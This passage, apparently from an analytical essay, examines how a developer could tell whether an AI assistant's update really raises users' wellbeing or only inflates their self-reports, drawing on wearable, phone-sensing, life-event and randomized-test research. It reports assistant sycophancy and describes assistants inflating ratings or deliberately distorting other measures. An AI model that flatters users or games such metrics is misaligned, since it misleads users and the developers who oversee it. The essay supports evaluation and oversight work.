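Wearable foundation models have advanced faster. A foundation model learns general patterns from a huge amount of unlabeled data, so researchers need relatively few labeled examples to adapt it to a task. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues at Apple, 2025) trained one on 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 people, using 27 hourly measures such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate. When combined with an earlier model of raw pulse signals and tested on people outside the training data, it detected pregnancy with an AUC of 0.92, respiratory infection with 0.76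 and injury with 0.69. Wearables can therefore detect some temporary changes in a person's condition, at least when the change affects the body.

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a still larger model from Google, trained on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people wearing Fitbits or Pixel Watches. The model learned by reconstructing stretches of data that the researchers had hidden. They then used it to predict 35 characteristics of other people, and it predicted 34 of them better than models built on hand-chosen features did. Accuracy kept improving as they increased the model's size and the amount of data together, with no sign of leveling off, so the disappointing results of 2021 and 2022 may not be the best achievable.

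Eight of the 35 tasks concerned mental health, including scores for depression, anxiety and stress, but none concerned life satisfaction or happiness. The tests also compared different people, which Narayanswamy and colleagues caution is distinct from forecasting how one person will change. They asked participants in the mental-health part of the project to give daily ratings of how they had been feeling. None of the 35 tasks involved predicting changes in those ratings, which would have been closer to what a developer needs.

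The model also used some of the same internal features to predict depression scores and insulin resistance, an early sign of diabetes risk. It may therefore be predicting depression partly from general physical health. If so, it could rank different people fairly well but miss a change in one person's mood, such as a man's relief after settling a long dispute with his brother, because his weight and fitness would be the same as before.

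### A German study of wellbeing

Most of this research is about illness. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used phone sensors, and only two were about general wellbeing. Half of the 65 had 52 participants or fewer.

A larger study of wellbeing, *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* (Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues, September 2026), analyzed 7,635 days of data from the Android phones of 553 adults, recorded in July 2020. At the end of two weeks, participants completed a questionnaire on their wellbeing over that period, with average scores from 1 to 5. The table shows how each of the ten sensing indicators, averaged over the two weeks, correlated with overall wellbeing.

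| Indicator | Correlation with wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Total time with the screen on | −.21 |
| Distance traveled | .10 |
| Geographic spread of places visited | .08 |
| Walking | .08 |
| Time in communication apps | −.06 |
| Time in social media apps | −.06 |
| Loudness of surroundings | −.06 |
| Cycling | .04 |
| Brightness of surroundings | .03 |
| Number of times the screen came on | −.01 |

Only the correlation for screen time was statistically significant. Errors in the questionnaire answers may have weakened all ten correlations. If self-ratings have a validity of about .6, as in the Toronto family study, and their errors are unrelated to behavior, then without those errors the correlation for screen time would be about −.35, but all the others would still be below .2 in magnitude.

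Screen time is hard to use as a marker of wellbeing when people use the assistant on their phones, because the conversations themselves add to it. A model trained on data like these would predict lower wellbeing for a user who spends an hour each evening talking through a problem, even if the conversations were helping.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that combinations of behavior matter more than single indicators. For example, a man who alternates between long walks and days on the sofa may have the same average activity as one who is moderately active every day. The researchers therefore used a statistical method to sort days into types and then group people by their mix of days. It produced eight types of day, such as sedentary days with heavy social media use, and seven groups of people, which they called lifestyle profiles.

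The seven profiles did not differ significantly in overall wellbeing (averages ranged from 3.41 to 3.60), positive feelings or satisfaction with relationships. They differed only in positive functioning, which covers energy, clear thinking and a sense of competence. Only one of the 21 pairs of profiles differed significantly on this measure. People in the "physically active and unplugged" profile averaged 3.94, compared with 3.61 for those in the "mobile and always-on social" profile, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73).

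Even this result is uncertain, because the overall test for positive functioning gave p = .04, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. Age could also explain some of the difference, since the always-on group was the youngest, with an average age of 35 compared with 42 for the whole sample. Zhu and colleagues say that the finding needs replication and that pandemic restrictions may have shaped the profiles. They found no evidence that the links between profile and wellbeing depended on personality, but estimate that they would have needed about 1,260 participants to detect small effects of that kind.

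The weak results may partly reflect what phones record. An hour in a social media app produces the same number whether the person spent it chatting with friends, scrolling through upsetting news, or cooking with the app left open.

### Learning the errors in self-reports

Even if a future model predicted users' wellbeing answers very accurately from phone data, its accuracy would not be independent evidence that the answers are right, because the model would have learned from such answers.

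The model can't learn the random error in people's answers, but it will learn any bias that correlates with their behavior. If outgoing people choose higher numbers than equally happy shy people, the model will predict higher scores for anyone who makes a lot of calls, so its predictions will share an error with the self-reports.

Fan and colleagues' training method rewards their model for reproducing errors in self-reports. The model receives a reward of 1 for predicting the questionnaire score exactly, and less the further it misses. If a student whose symptoms warrant a 4 reports a 1, the model receives the full reward for predicting 1 and only about 0.04 for predicting 4.

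A developer could limit the damage by fitting the model before launching the assistant and leaving it unchanged, so that later inflation would not enter through new training data. Refitting the model to recent answers would hide the inflation completely. In an ordinary linear regression, the average prediction always equals the average answer in the data used for fitting. If an assistant added a point to everyone's answer, the refitted model would add a point to every prediction, and the two averages would still match.

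An unchanged model becomes outdated when manufacturers change their software. *Passive sensing at scale to advance the understanding of mental health* (Doherty, Bucci and colleagues, 2025) says such changes have disrupted or even ended past research projects. An unchanged model would also respond weakly to real improvements in wellbeing. Suppose its predictions correlate .3 with people's answers, and that a user whose life improves starts to behave more like people who were happier all along. A real one-point gain would then raise the prediction by only about 0.09 points on average (.3 squared), which is easy to mistake for no change.

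#### Models trained on other outcomes

Several of the metabolic tasks in the study by Narayanswamy and colleagues used laboratory results, such as blood sugar and triglycerides. Participants who want to please researchers may exaggerate their happiness, but this doesn't change their blood test results. Agreement between a wearable model and the laboratory is therefore good evidence that both have detected something real. All eight mental-health tasks, by contrast, used questionnaire scores or participants' own reports of diagnoses and medication.

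Self-reports aren't necessarily bad training data. The pregnancies in the study by Erturk and colleagues were also self-reported, but a mistaken report of pregnancy comes to light within months, whereas no later event reveals that someone's 8 for life satisfaction was mistaken.

Medical records are a possible substitute. Doherty and colleagues propose collecting sensor data from very large numbers of people at high risk of mental health problems, such as adolescents and young adults, and linking it to their clinical records. A model that predicted later diagnoses would not depend on the answers people gave to an app, but it would still rely partly on self-reports, because clinicians diagnose depression partly from what patients tell them. Only nine of the studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed used clinician-confirmed diagnoses.

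Medication records are hard to interpret. Erturk and colleagues found that pulse signals were especially good at identifying people who took antidepressants. The model may have detected low mood or the drug's effect on the heart, which could be present whether or not the patient felt better.

The German lifestyle profiles avoid the circularity in a different way. The researchers formed them without using the wellbeing answers, so errors in those answers could not have affected the profiles. However, the profiles were only weakly related to wellbeing.

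### Missing data and devices left at home

Phones and wearables fail to record much of what people do. Yi and colleagues asked nurses in their study to keep their phones with them during waking hours, but obtained only 62% of the expected acceleration data and 58% of the expected location data. The data may also be less accurate for some groups. Doherty and colleagues warn that the optical sensors in wearables may work less well on darker skin.

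Models can fill many of the gaps in phone and wearable data. Erturk and colleagues replaced each missing value with the average for all participants and marked it as missing, which worked better than using the person's own average. When Narayanswamy and colleagues hid an hour of data from a day, their model recovered the daily step count with 99.7% accuracy. But the researchers chose which data to hide, whereas in ordinary life people sometimes switch off a phone or leave a watch on the charger for reasons related to how they feel. Among the students studied by Müller and colleagues, those with more symptoms of depression had fewer location records, and the number of records was one of the most useful predictors.

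Zhu and colleagues assumed that gaps in their data came mainly from temporary faults in the phone or app. They discarded days on which every indicator was zero or missing, and excluded participants with fewer than eight usable days out of 14. Days with only a little data remained. About 13% of the days in the study showed little phone use and little movement, and the researchers suggest that people spent them mostly away from their phones. Someone who went hiking without her phone could therefore have the same record as someone who stayed in bed.

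Gaps in phone and watch data could mislead a developer in either direction. A user who feels better may go out more but leave his phone behind, so his data show less activity while his self-reports rise. Another may become depressed, stop charging his watch, and drop out of the comparison. A developer would need to record how much data each user supplies before and after the launch, and check whether users who stop supplying it had been giving different answers from the rest.

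## Quitting, moving and separating as later evidence

Phones and wearables mostly record everyday habits. Researchers have also looked at whether people who give low ratings later leave a job, a home or a partner. These decisions are much rarer than a walk or a phone call, but harder to dismiss as evidence because people usually give up a lot when they leave.

### The argument from costly acts

A woman might rate her job 9 out of 10 to be polite to an interviewer, but she wouldn't resign for that reason. Someone who resigns can lose months of pay, and someone who separates can lose a home and daily contact with their children, so people seldom do either unless they are unhappy with what they have or expect something better.

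Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, use decisions such as quitting, moving and separating to test ratings. They reason that nobody can check a feeling directly, but later actions can reveal it. If people become less likely to leave as their actual satisfaction rises, and also as their reported satisfaction rises, then reported satisfaction probably follows actual satisfaction.

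Restless people might both complain more and move more, so low ratings could predict moves even if they didn't reflect satisfaction with a particular home. Kaiser and Oswald therefore also tested whether people were more likely to leave after a year in which they gave a lower rating than their usual one. Comparing people with themselves in this way removes the effect of any trait that stays the same from year to year.

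### Exits in three countries

*Job Satisfaction, Wage Changes and Quits* (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey, 1999) found in ten rounds of a German survey that dissatisfied workers were more likely to quit. Kaiser and Oswald extended the test to four kinds of event, using annual surveys from Germany (1984 to 2018), the United Kingdom (1996 to 2020) and Australia (2001 to 2020). They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital by the next year.

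The study covers about 700,000 observations. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes them as nearly 700,000 people, but the figure appears to count yearly answers, and many people answered year after year.

In all three countries, the lower the rating, the more likely the event. According to Scientific American, people who rated their job 2 out of 7 had a 25% probability of quitting, compared with 10% for those who rated it 6. The article gives the period as the next quarter, but the surveys were annual, so it was presumably the next year. The relationship was nearly linear, though somewhat steeper at low ratings, and allowing for a curve barely improved the predictions. In the British data, the relationship was least linear for separation from a partner. The pattern looked almost the same when Kaiser and Oswald compared each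 person with themselves over time and controlled for changes in income, marital circumstances and number of children.

They also compared a single satisfaction rating with a set of social and economic variables, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table shows each model's adjusted R², the share of the variation in exits that the model accounts for, with a penalty for extra variables. The first figure in each pair is for the rating and the second is for the set of variables.

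| Event in the following year | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving home | .091 / .089 | .177 / .173 | .195 / .220 |
| Separating from a partner | .154 / .151 | .192 / .180 | .193 / .191 |
| Changing jobs | .103 / .090 | .044 / .020 | .200 / .186 |
| Going into hospital | .135 / .132 | .162 / .165 | .127 / .129 |

The rating did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. Most of the margins are small, and Kaiser and Oswald concede that the result is not conclusive. Twelve coin tosses would produce at least nine heads about 7% of the time. Both models also include the person's age, the survey year and the person's average tendency to leave, so an R² of .154 does not mean that satisfaction with a partner explains 15% of separations. Still, it is impressive that one number chosen in a few seconds does about as well as a long list of facts about someone's circumstances.

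The hospital results are harder to interpret as a test of acts that require sacrifice. A doctor or relative often makes the decision to go to hospital, and a man who rates his health 3 may simply know that he is ill. The social and economic variables also included no objective measure of health, the obvious alternative predictor to the rating.

#### How much one exit reveals

A single person's decision is weak evidence, especially a decision to stay, because three-quarters of people who rate their job 2 are still in it a year later. If a company employs equal numbers of people who rate their job 2 and people who rate it 6, the figures above imply that about 71% of those who quit within the year will come from the dissatisfied group. That group will also make up 45% of those who stay, only slightly less than its original 50% share.

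The ratings in this study were also about particular parts of life. A developer who rewards an assistant for a single life-satisfaction rating can't assume it predicts resignations as well as a question about the job does. The developer would do better to ask users separately about work, home and relationships, and compare those answers with whether they later quit, move or separate, respectively.

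### Illness and death

Ratings of life as a whole have a longer record of predicting illness and death. Scientific American mentions a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower were more likely to die by suicide over the next 20 years. *Association Between Subjective Well-being and Living Longer Without Disability or Illness* cites a meta-analysis of 62 studies with a pooled hazard ratio of 0.92 for death from any cause (95% interval 0.905 to 0.934), meaning that people with high wellbeing died at a rate about 8% lower than people with lower wellbeing.

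Some individual studies report much larger differences between the extremes. *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* describes a study of 73,904 Canadians in which people who were very dissatisfied with life died at 1.70 times the rate of those who were satisfied or very satisfied (interval 1.16 to 2.51), after adjustment for many other factors.

In *Life satisfaction as compared with traditional risk factors*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 153,810 British adults without cardiovascular disease for a median of 12.9 years. They took outcomes from hospital records and death certificates, so participants could not distort them. Those with low life satisfaction developed cardiovascular disease at 1.84 times the rate of those with high satisfaction (1.63 to 2.07). The analysis controlled for age, sex, race, education, income, neighborhood deprivation, weight, smoking,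 alcohol, diet, exercise, high blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol.

However, only 1.5% of participants were in the low group. For the 75% in the middle, the ratio was 1.18. The life-satisfaction score also summed five answers, including one about satisfaction with health. That answer was the strongest predictor by itself, with a ratio of 2.39 between the least and most satisfied, compared with 1.61 for general happiness. Part of the result may therefore only reflect that people who feel ill are often ill.

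*Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016) examined this possibility in 719,671 British women, with a median age of 59, who had no heart disease, stroke, cancer or chronic lung disease at the start. The women answered "How often do you feel happy?", a question about feelings rather than life satisfaction. Over about ten years, 31,531 of them died. After adjustment for age alone, unhappy women died at 1.29 times the rate of women who were happy most of the time. The ratio fell to 1.02 after adjustment for self-rated health, and to 0.98 (0.94 to 1.01) after also controlling for treated illnesses, smoking, deprivation and other characteristics. The German Aging Survey, which *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* also summarizes, produced a similar result for life satisfaction, whose link with mortality disappeared after controls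 for self-rated health and physical activity.

These controls may remove too much of the link between unhappiness and death, because some unhappy women may rate their health as worse than it is, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their questionnaire also asked about health before happiness, which could have influenced how happy women said they were. But the simplest explanation is that illness causes both unhappiness and death, and the study gives good reason to doubt that happiness by itself protects people much.

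Ratings can still contain information under this explanation, because illness makes people unhappy and an honest rating should partly reflect that. But the explanation matters to a developer looking for evidence that an assistant has helped. If happiness doesn't prolong life, an assistant could make thousands of users happier without preventing any deaths, so an unchanged death rate wouldn't show whether their higher ratings were true.

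### Ratings that an assistant has raised

These studies show that ratings in ordinary surveys help predict what people will later do or suffer, but not that ratings remain informative once an assistant has learned to raise them. Adding the same amount to everyone's answer leaves correlations unchanged, so inflated ratings could predict resignations just as well.

The inflation would show only in the quit rate at each rating. If the job-satisfaction figures follow a straight line, 17.5% of people who answer 4 out of 7 quit, and 13.75% of people who answer 5 do. If an assistant adds a point to everyone's answer, the people who used to answer 4 now answer 5, but 17.5% of them still quit.

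This signal is usable in principle, but a hiring boom would also produce it, so the developer would again need to compare users with similar people who don't use the assistant.

In *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, Harrison asked whether people have become happier over several decades while grading their lives more strictly. He expected stricter grading to weaken the link between reported happiness and major decisions such as quitting a job or separating, but found that the link had held steady or grown slightly stronger. Commenters replied that divorce and changing jobs have probably become easier, and that a stretched scale could strengthen or weaken the link, depending on the scale's shape. Harrison accepted the second point. One commenter also cited work by the psychometrician Roger Millsap showing that a rating can predict an outcome equally well in two groups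 because its meaning differs between them. A stable link is therefore poor evidence that people still mean the same thing by a given rating.

### Waiting for people to leave

In the three national surveys, about 10% of people changed jobs each year, and roughly the same share moved home or stayed in hospital (the German data showed fewer moves because they covered only heads of household). Only 1 to 2% of couples separated. Among 1,000 users with partners, a developer could expect 10 to 20 separations a year, too few to reveal a modest change in satisfaction. The evidence also arrives late. If a January update inflates users' ratings of their marriages, the developer may have replaced that version several times before enough of those marriages end to raise suspicion.

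#### People who stay

Many dissatisfied people stay because they have no better alternative. Someone may hate a job but need its health insurance, or stay in a marriage because neither spouse can afford the rent alone. In *Job Satisfaction and Quits*, Lévy-Garboua, Montmarquette and Simonnet (2007) treat job satisfaction as a preference for the present job over the available alternatives. They used a statistical model and German data from 1985 to 2003 to predict each worker's satisfaction, then took the difference between the actual and predicted answers. This difference predicted quitting better than the satisfaction rating itself.

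Whether people quit, move or separate depends partly on their opportunities. A user who writes a better CV with an assistant's help may become more likely to quit even though he likes his job as much as before. Poorer users can become much more miserable without being able to leave, so a check based on exits would be least sensitive for them.

*Psychometric functioning, measurement invariance, and external associations of the Relationship Assessment Scale* cites research in which people in low-satisfaction marriages were about twice as likely to divorce as people in high-satisfaction ones. But separation is so rare that most unhappy couples will still be together at the end of any one year.

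#### People who leave because they are better

Leaving can also be a sign that someone's life is improving. A woman who has been depressed for years may find the energy to leave a job she dislikes. If she reports feeling better and then quits, her quitting would not show that her rating was wrong.

Chadi and Hetschko (2021), in *How Job Changes Affect People's Lives*, found that Germans who changed jobs reported relatively high life satisfaction at first, but those who changed jobs because their plant had closed did not. A developer would therefore need to know why someone left, which a new employer's name on a profile doesn't show. The improvement may also be temporary. Gielen (2009), in *Repeated Job Quits*, notes that quitting often brings higher pay and job satisfaction, yet many British workers who quit do so again within one or two years. Some use the first new job to get to a better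 one, while others find it worse than they expected.

The order of events helps a little in interpreting a resignation. A low rating, then a resignation, then a higher rating is consistent with leaving a bad job. When a resignation follows a high rating, the rating may have been inflated, or the user may have recovered or received a better offer.

### Decisions made with the assistant's help

Quitting, moving or separating is a useful check on self-reported wellbeing because it seems independent of the conversation in which the user gave the rating, but that independence is doubtful when the same assistant helps the user decide whether to leave. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users. Of the remaining 639,000 or so, roughly 38,000 (6%) asked what the user should do in their own life. Career questions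 made up 26% of these and relationship questions 12%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The share of conversations seeking life advice may be higher for ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report on the document, in which nearly half of the life-advice chats were about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

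In some of this advice, the assistant is probably telling users what they want to hear. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior, such as failing to push back, in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a man complains about his wife every evening and the assistant keeps agreeing with him, he may leave a marriage he would otherwise have thought worth repairing.

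The assistant could also change how the relationship feels. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an AI for three weeks or had no AI. Those with a sycophantic AI still preferred advice from friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than those with a neutral one. The effect is small (0.19 standard deviations), and a shift in whom people want to ask for advice is a much smaller change than a divorce.

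It is unclear how often an assistant's advice determines whether people quit, move or separate. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 70.5% of people who had discussed relationships and 64.8% of those who had discussed careers said they had followed the advice. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. But these are self-reports, and in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, chatbot advice did not change people's donations.

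If an assistant influences these decisions, it can distort the check in either direction. Encouraging users to leave will make honest ratings look inflated, while discouraging them will hide real dissatisfaction. A developer could exclude users who had discussed the decision with the assistant, but people mostly ask whether to leave when they are already unhappy, so this would remove many of the users whose ratings most needed checking.

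## Testing whether a reported gain is real

Informant ratings, sensor data and later decisions all contain too much error to show whether one user's self-report is right. Deciding whether to keep an update is easier, because only the average across users matters, and most individual errors cancel out in it. A developer can randomly assign users to the new or old version of the assistant, then compare the gain in self-reports with the gain in a second source.

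Companies already do parts of this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests in which the company gives a candidate model to a few users before launch and looks at their ratings and usage. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. These are associations, so happier people may simply approach AI differently. Testing an update's effect on wellbeing would require both asking users about their wellbeing and randomly assigning who gets the update.

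### Comparing two gains

Take the earlier equations for the self-report S and the informant's rating I, and add inflation, B, to the self-report:

S = aW + B + e

I = bW + f

As before, W is actual wellbeing, e and f are the raters' errors, and a and b are the validity coefficients, which come from ordinary surveys. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the errors largely cancel when the developer subtracts one group's average from the other's:

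gain in S = a × (gain in W) + inflation

gain in I = b × (gain in W)

Without inflation, the gain in W equals the gain in S divided by a, and therefore

expected gain in I = (b / a) × (gain in S)

Suppose self-reports rise by 0.20 standard deviations (0.4 points on the 0 to 10 scale if the standard deviation is 2 points), and a and b are both 0.6, close to the estimates in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*. If the gain is real, wellbeing has risen by 0.20 / 0.6 = 0.33 standard deviations, and informants' ratings should rise by 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20. If the gain is all inflation, their ratings should not rise. If half of it is inflation, they should rise by 0.10.

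This prediction depends only on the ratio of a to b. Even if shared error has made both raters look more accurate than they are, and the true coefficients are both 0.5, a real gain should still raise informants' ratings by 0.20.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, prove the general rule that if a randomized treatment changes several measures only by changing the one thing they all measure, its effect on each measure divided by that measure's coefficient is the same for all of them. In the example, this ratio is 0.33 for both sources if the gain is real, but 0.33 for self-reports and zero for informants if the treatment only inflates self-reports.

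The comparison shows only how much more the new version inflates answers than the old one does. If both versions add a point to everyone's rating, the groups will not differ. A better control group would use a version not trained on wellbeing ratings, or no assistant at all. The second option is feasible. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants.

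### How many users the test needs

Chance differences between the groups can hide a gain or imitate one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the standard calculation. For two equal groups, the number of rated users in each is

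n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

To distinguish a real gain from pure inflation, the developer needs to detect a difference of 0.20 in informants' ratings, which takes about 392 rated users per group. More users have to take part because some will have no informant who answers. In the exercise trial by Chrystal and colleagues, 43% of participants had an informant who answered at the start. At that rate, about 915 users per group would have to take part.

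To distinguish a real gain from one that is half inflation, a study must detect a difference of 0.10. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample, to about 1,570 users with informant ratings per group, or about 3,660 per group when users without ratings are included.

A behavioral marker requires calculating its validity first. Substantive conversation, for example, correlated 0.15 with self-reported life satisfaction. If its errors are independent of those in the self-reports, its validity is that correlation divided by the self-reports' validity, or 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. A real gain of 0.33 in wellbeing should then raise the marker by only 0.083.

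| Second source | Comparison | Difference to detect | Rated or recorded users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informant | Real gain or pure inflation | 0.20 | 392 |
| One informant | Real gain or half-inflated gain | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Average of three informants | Real gain or pure inflation | 0.26 | 240 |
| Marker correlating 0.15 with self-reports | Real gain or pure inflation | 0.083 | 2,260 |
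| Marker correlating 0.03 with self-reports | Real gain or pure inflation | 0.017 | 56,500 |

The last row is for phone-sensed activity in the large Android study. A company with millions of users could more easily record activity on 56,500 phones per group than persuade 392 informants to answer a survey. But the test would then depend on detecting a shift of 0.017 standard deviations, and a new version could easily cause a shift that small just by changing how often people pick up their phones.

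With 392 rated users per group, the 95% interval around the informants' gain extends about 0.14 in each direction. If their ratings rise by 0.10, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so the self-reported gain could be entirely real or entirely inflated. A rise that isn't statistically significant does not show that the self-reports were inflated, so the developer should report the interval. With 1,570 users per group, the interval around the same rise would run from about 0.03 to 0.17, which would rule out both possibilities.

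These figures also treat the gain in self-reports as known to be exactly 0.20. That is reasonable if hundreds of thousands of users answer the wellbeing question. If only the rated users answer it, testing whether the two gains differ takes about 500 users per group instead of 392.

A gain of 0.20 may be too optimistic. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it, and had no significant effect on broader psychological wellbeing. Updating an assistant would presumably change people's lives less than taking it away. If self-reports rise by only 0.10, all the samples in the table must be four times as large. Distinguishing a real gain from one that is half inflation would then take almost 6,300 rated users per group, which requires nearly 15,000 users at the exercise trial's response rate.

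#### Making the sample smaller

A developer needs fewer informants if it collects their ratings before the update as well as after, because it can then subtract the part of each later rating that the earlier one predicts. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, reanalyzed an experiment in which canvassers talked to people about immigration. Adjusting for the views people had expressed beforehand cut the standard error of the main effect from 0.213 to 0.099, as much as having 4.6 times as many participants would. Opinions about immigration are very stable, so the reduction would be smaller for wellbeing. If an informant's earlier and later ratings correlate 0.6, the number needed falls by 36%, from 392 to about 250.

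Asking three informants about each user cuts the number of users to about 240 but raises the number of informants from 392 to more than 700. Fu and Green work out a similar choice for a researcher who has one measure, 500 participants and $5,000 to spend. The best plan is to add one measure and 400 people if the existing measure is reliable, or two measures and 300 people if it is unreliable. They assume that a new measure costs $1,000 however many people take part, whereas every extra informant is another person to ask. A developer should therefore prefer one informant each for more users, unless willing users are scarce.

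### Why the test fails for a single user

A developer might also want to find the particular users whose ratings the assistant has inflated. If both validity coefficients are 0.6 and the errors are independent, self-reports and informant ratings correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The part of a self-report that an informant's rating cannot predict then has a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.36²) = 0.93

That is only slightly less than the 1.00 that remains without an informant. Inflation of one standard deviation, enough to turn a 6 into an 8, is about as large as an ordinary disagreement between spouses.

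Suppose the developer flags users whose self-reports exceed the prediction by a margin that only 5% of honest users would reach. The rule would catch about 28% of users whose reports are inflated by a full standard deviation. If one user in ten has a report inflated by that much, the rule would flag 28 users with inflated reports and 45 honest users out of every 1,000, so most flagged users would be honest.

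The method is still unreliable when each user is compared with his own past. If 30% of the variance in each rating is random error, as reliability estimates for single life-satisfaction questions suggest, the gap between a user's rating and his informant's will change by about 1.1 standard deviations from one survey to the next even if the user's wellbeing hasn't changed.

The group test uses the same noisy ratings, but the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With 392 rated users in each group, the difference between the averages typically varies by about 0.07 by chance. A developer can therefore learn that an update has inflated ratings without being able to identify any user whose rating is wrong. It would also be unfair to use this evidence to tell a user that his own rating of 8 isn't believable.

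### When the assumptions fail

The calculation makes three assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee: that errors in the two sources are independent, that users with informants are like those without, and that the assistant affects the second source only by affecting wellbeing.

#### Shared errors and private gains

Users may describe their lives to informants as favorably as they do in their self-reports, which would inflate the informants' ratings too. If 30% of the inflation carries over, a self-reported gain of 0.20 that is entirely inflation raises informant ratings by 0.06. A real gain would raise them by 0.20, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.14, which takes about 800 rated users per group. A developer who ignored the carryover would mistake part of the inflation for a real gain.

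Private feelings cause the opposite mistake, in which a developer takes part of a real gain for inflation. In the earlier hypothetical case where much of wellbeing is invisible to others, self-reports had a validity of 0.84 and informant reports 0.48. If a real gain, spread evenly over visible and private wellbeing, raised self-reports by 0.20, it would raise informants' ratings by only 0.11. A developer who expected both to rise by 0.20 would wrongly attribute more than 40% of the gain to inflation. If the assistant had relieved a worry that the user never mentioned to anyone, informants' ratings might not rise at all. Informants who are slow to notice change would mislead the developer in the same way.

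A developer could use a third group of users to learn how much informants' ratings rise when people's lives improve. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt show that when the coefficients are unknown, two measures are enough for a test only if there are at least three groups. With two groups, some ratio of a to b will fit almost any pair of gains. Suppose a third group receives therapy that raises self-reports by 0.30 and informants' ratings by 0.15. Informants' ratings rose half as much as self-reports, so an assistant that raises self-reports by 0.20 should raise informants' ratings by 0.10. If they don't rise, the assistant has affected self-reports in a way that the therapy did not. The developer would still have to trust that the therapy patients weren't exaggerating, and would need 1,570 rated users per group to detect the smaller expected rise.

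Even then, a mismatch would not prove that the self-reports were inflated, because wellbeing may not be one thing. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale on 12,135 older Americans and rejected the hypothesis that its five statements reflect a single cause with uniform effects (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). Agreement with four of the statements predicted a lower risk of death over four years, but agreement with "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" did not. An assistant that helped people make peace with their regrets might produce a real increase in agreement with that statement without changing anything their friends could see. The developer should treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by checking which statements' scores changed.

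Fu and Green also recommend checking whether the measures have the same scaling and error size in both groups. This could expose an assistant that persuades only some users to exaggerate, but it would miss one that raises everyone's answer by the same amount.

#### Informants who do not answer

Dividing 392 by the response rate corrects for the number of missing informants, but the test would still underrepresent lonely users, who tend to have fewer informants.

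Uneven dropout between the groups is even more dangerous because it can produce an apparent gain when wellbeing hasn't improved. If the new version makes the worst-off 5% of users lose touch with their informants, and those ratings disappear, the average of the remaining ratings rises by 0.11 standard deviations, more than half the rise that a real gain should produce.

It is hard to keep dropout equal between groups. Zhao and colleagues asked their control group to give up AI for one day, rather than not at all, partly to prevent uneven dropout. Two weeks after the experiment, 76% of the people who had given up AI for two weeks answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the control group. The reduction in loneliness at that point (0.16 standard deviations) may therefore partly reflect who replied. A developer should choose the informants before assigning the versions, try equally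 hard to reach them in both groups, and compare the earlier ratings of those who later answered and those who didn't.

#### Effects that bypass wellbeing

Reminders to walk can raise step counts directly, rather than by improving wellbeing. Similarly, an assistant that drafts warmer text messages may raise a distant friend's rating of the user's wellbeing, because the friend has little other evidence. Fu and Green use the term "exclusion restriction" for the requirement that a treatment not affect the errors in a measure. An inflated self-report violates this requirement, and the two-source test works only if the second source meets it.

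An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much a marker can change on its own. People who gave up AI for two weeks reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact than the control group, partly because they asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. If contact correlated 0.15 with self-reported wellbeing, a rise that large would imply a gain of more than 0.4 in self-reports, but the experiment found no significant gain in broader wellbeing. The contact was itself self-reported, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, although people also naturally ask colleagues more questions at work when they can't ask a chatbot.

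Informants may use the same assistant. If an update improves a wife's own mood, she may rate her husband's wellbeing higher. Informants should preferably keep the old version during the test, and neither they nor the users should know who has the new one. In the canvassing experiment, participants did not know that the surveys were connected to the canvasser's visit, so they were less likely to answer to please anyone. The next section covers the separate problem of an assistant deliberately distorting the second source.

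### Correcting a large sample with a small one

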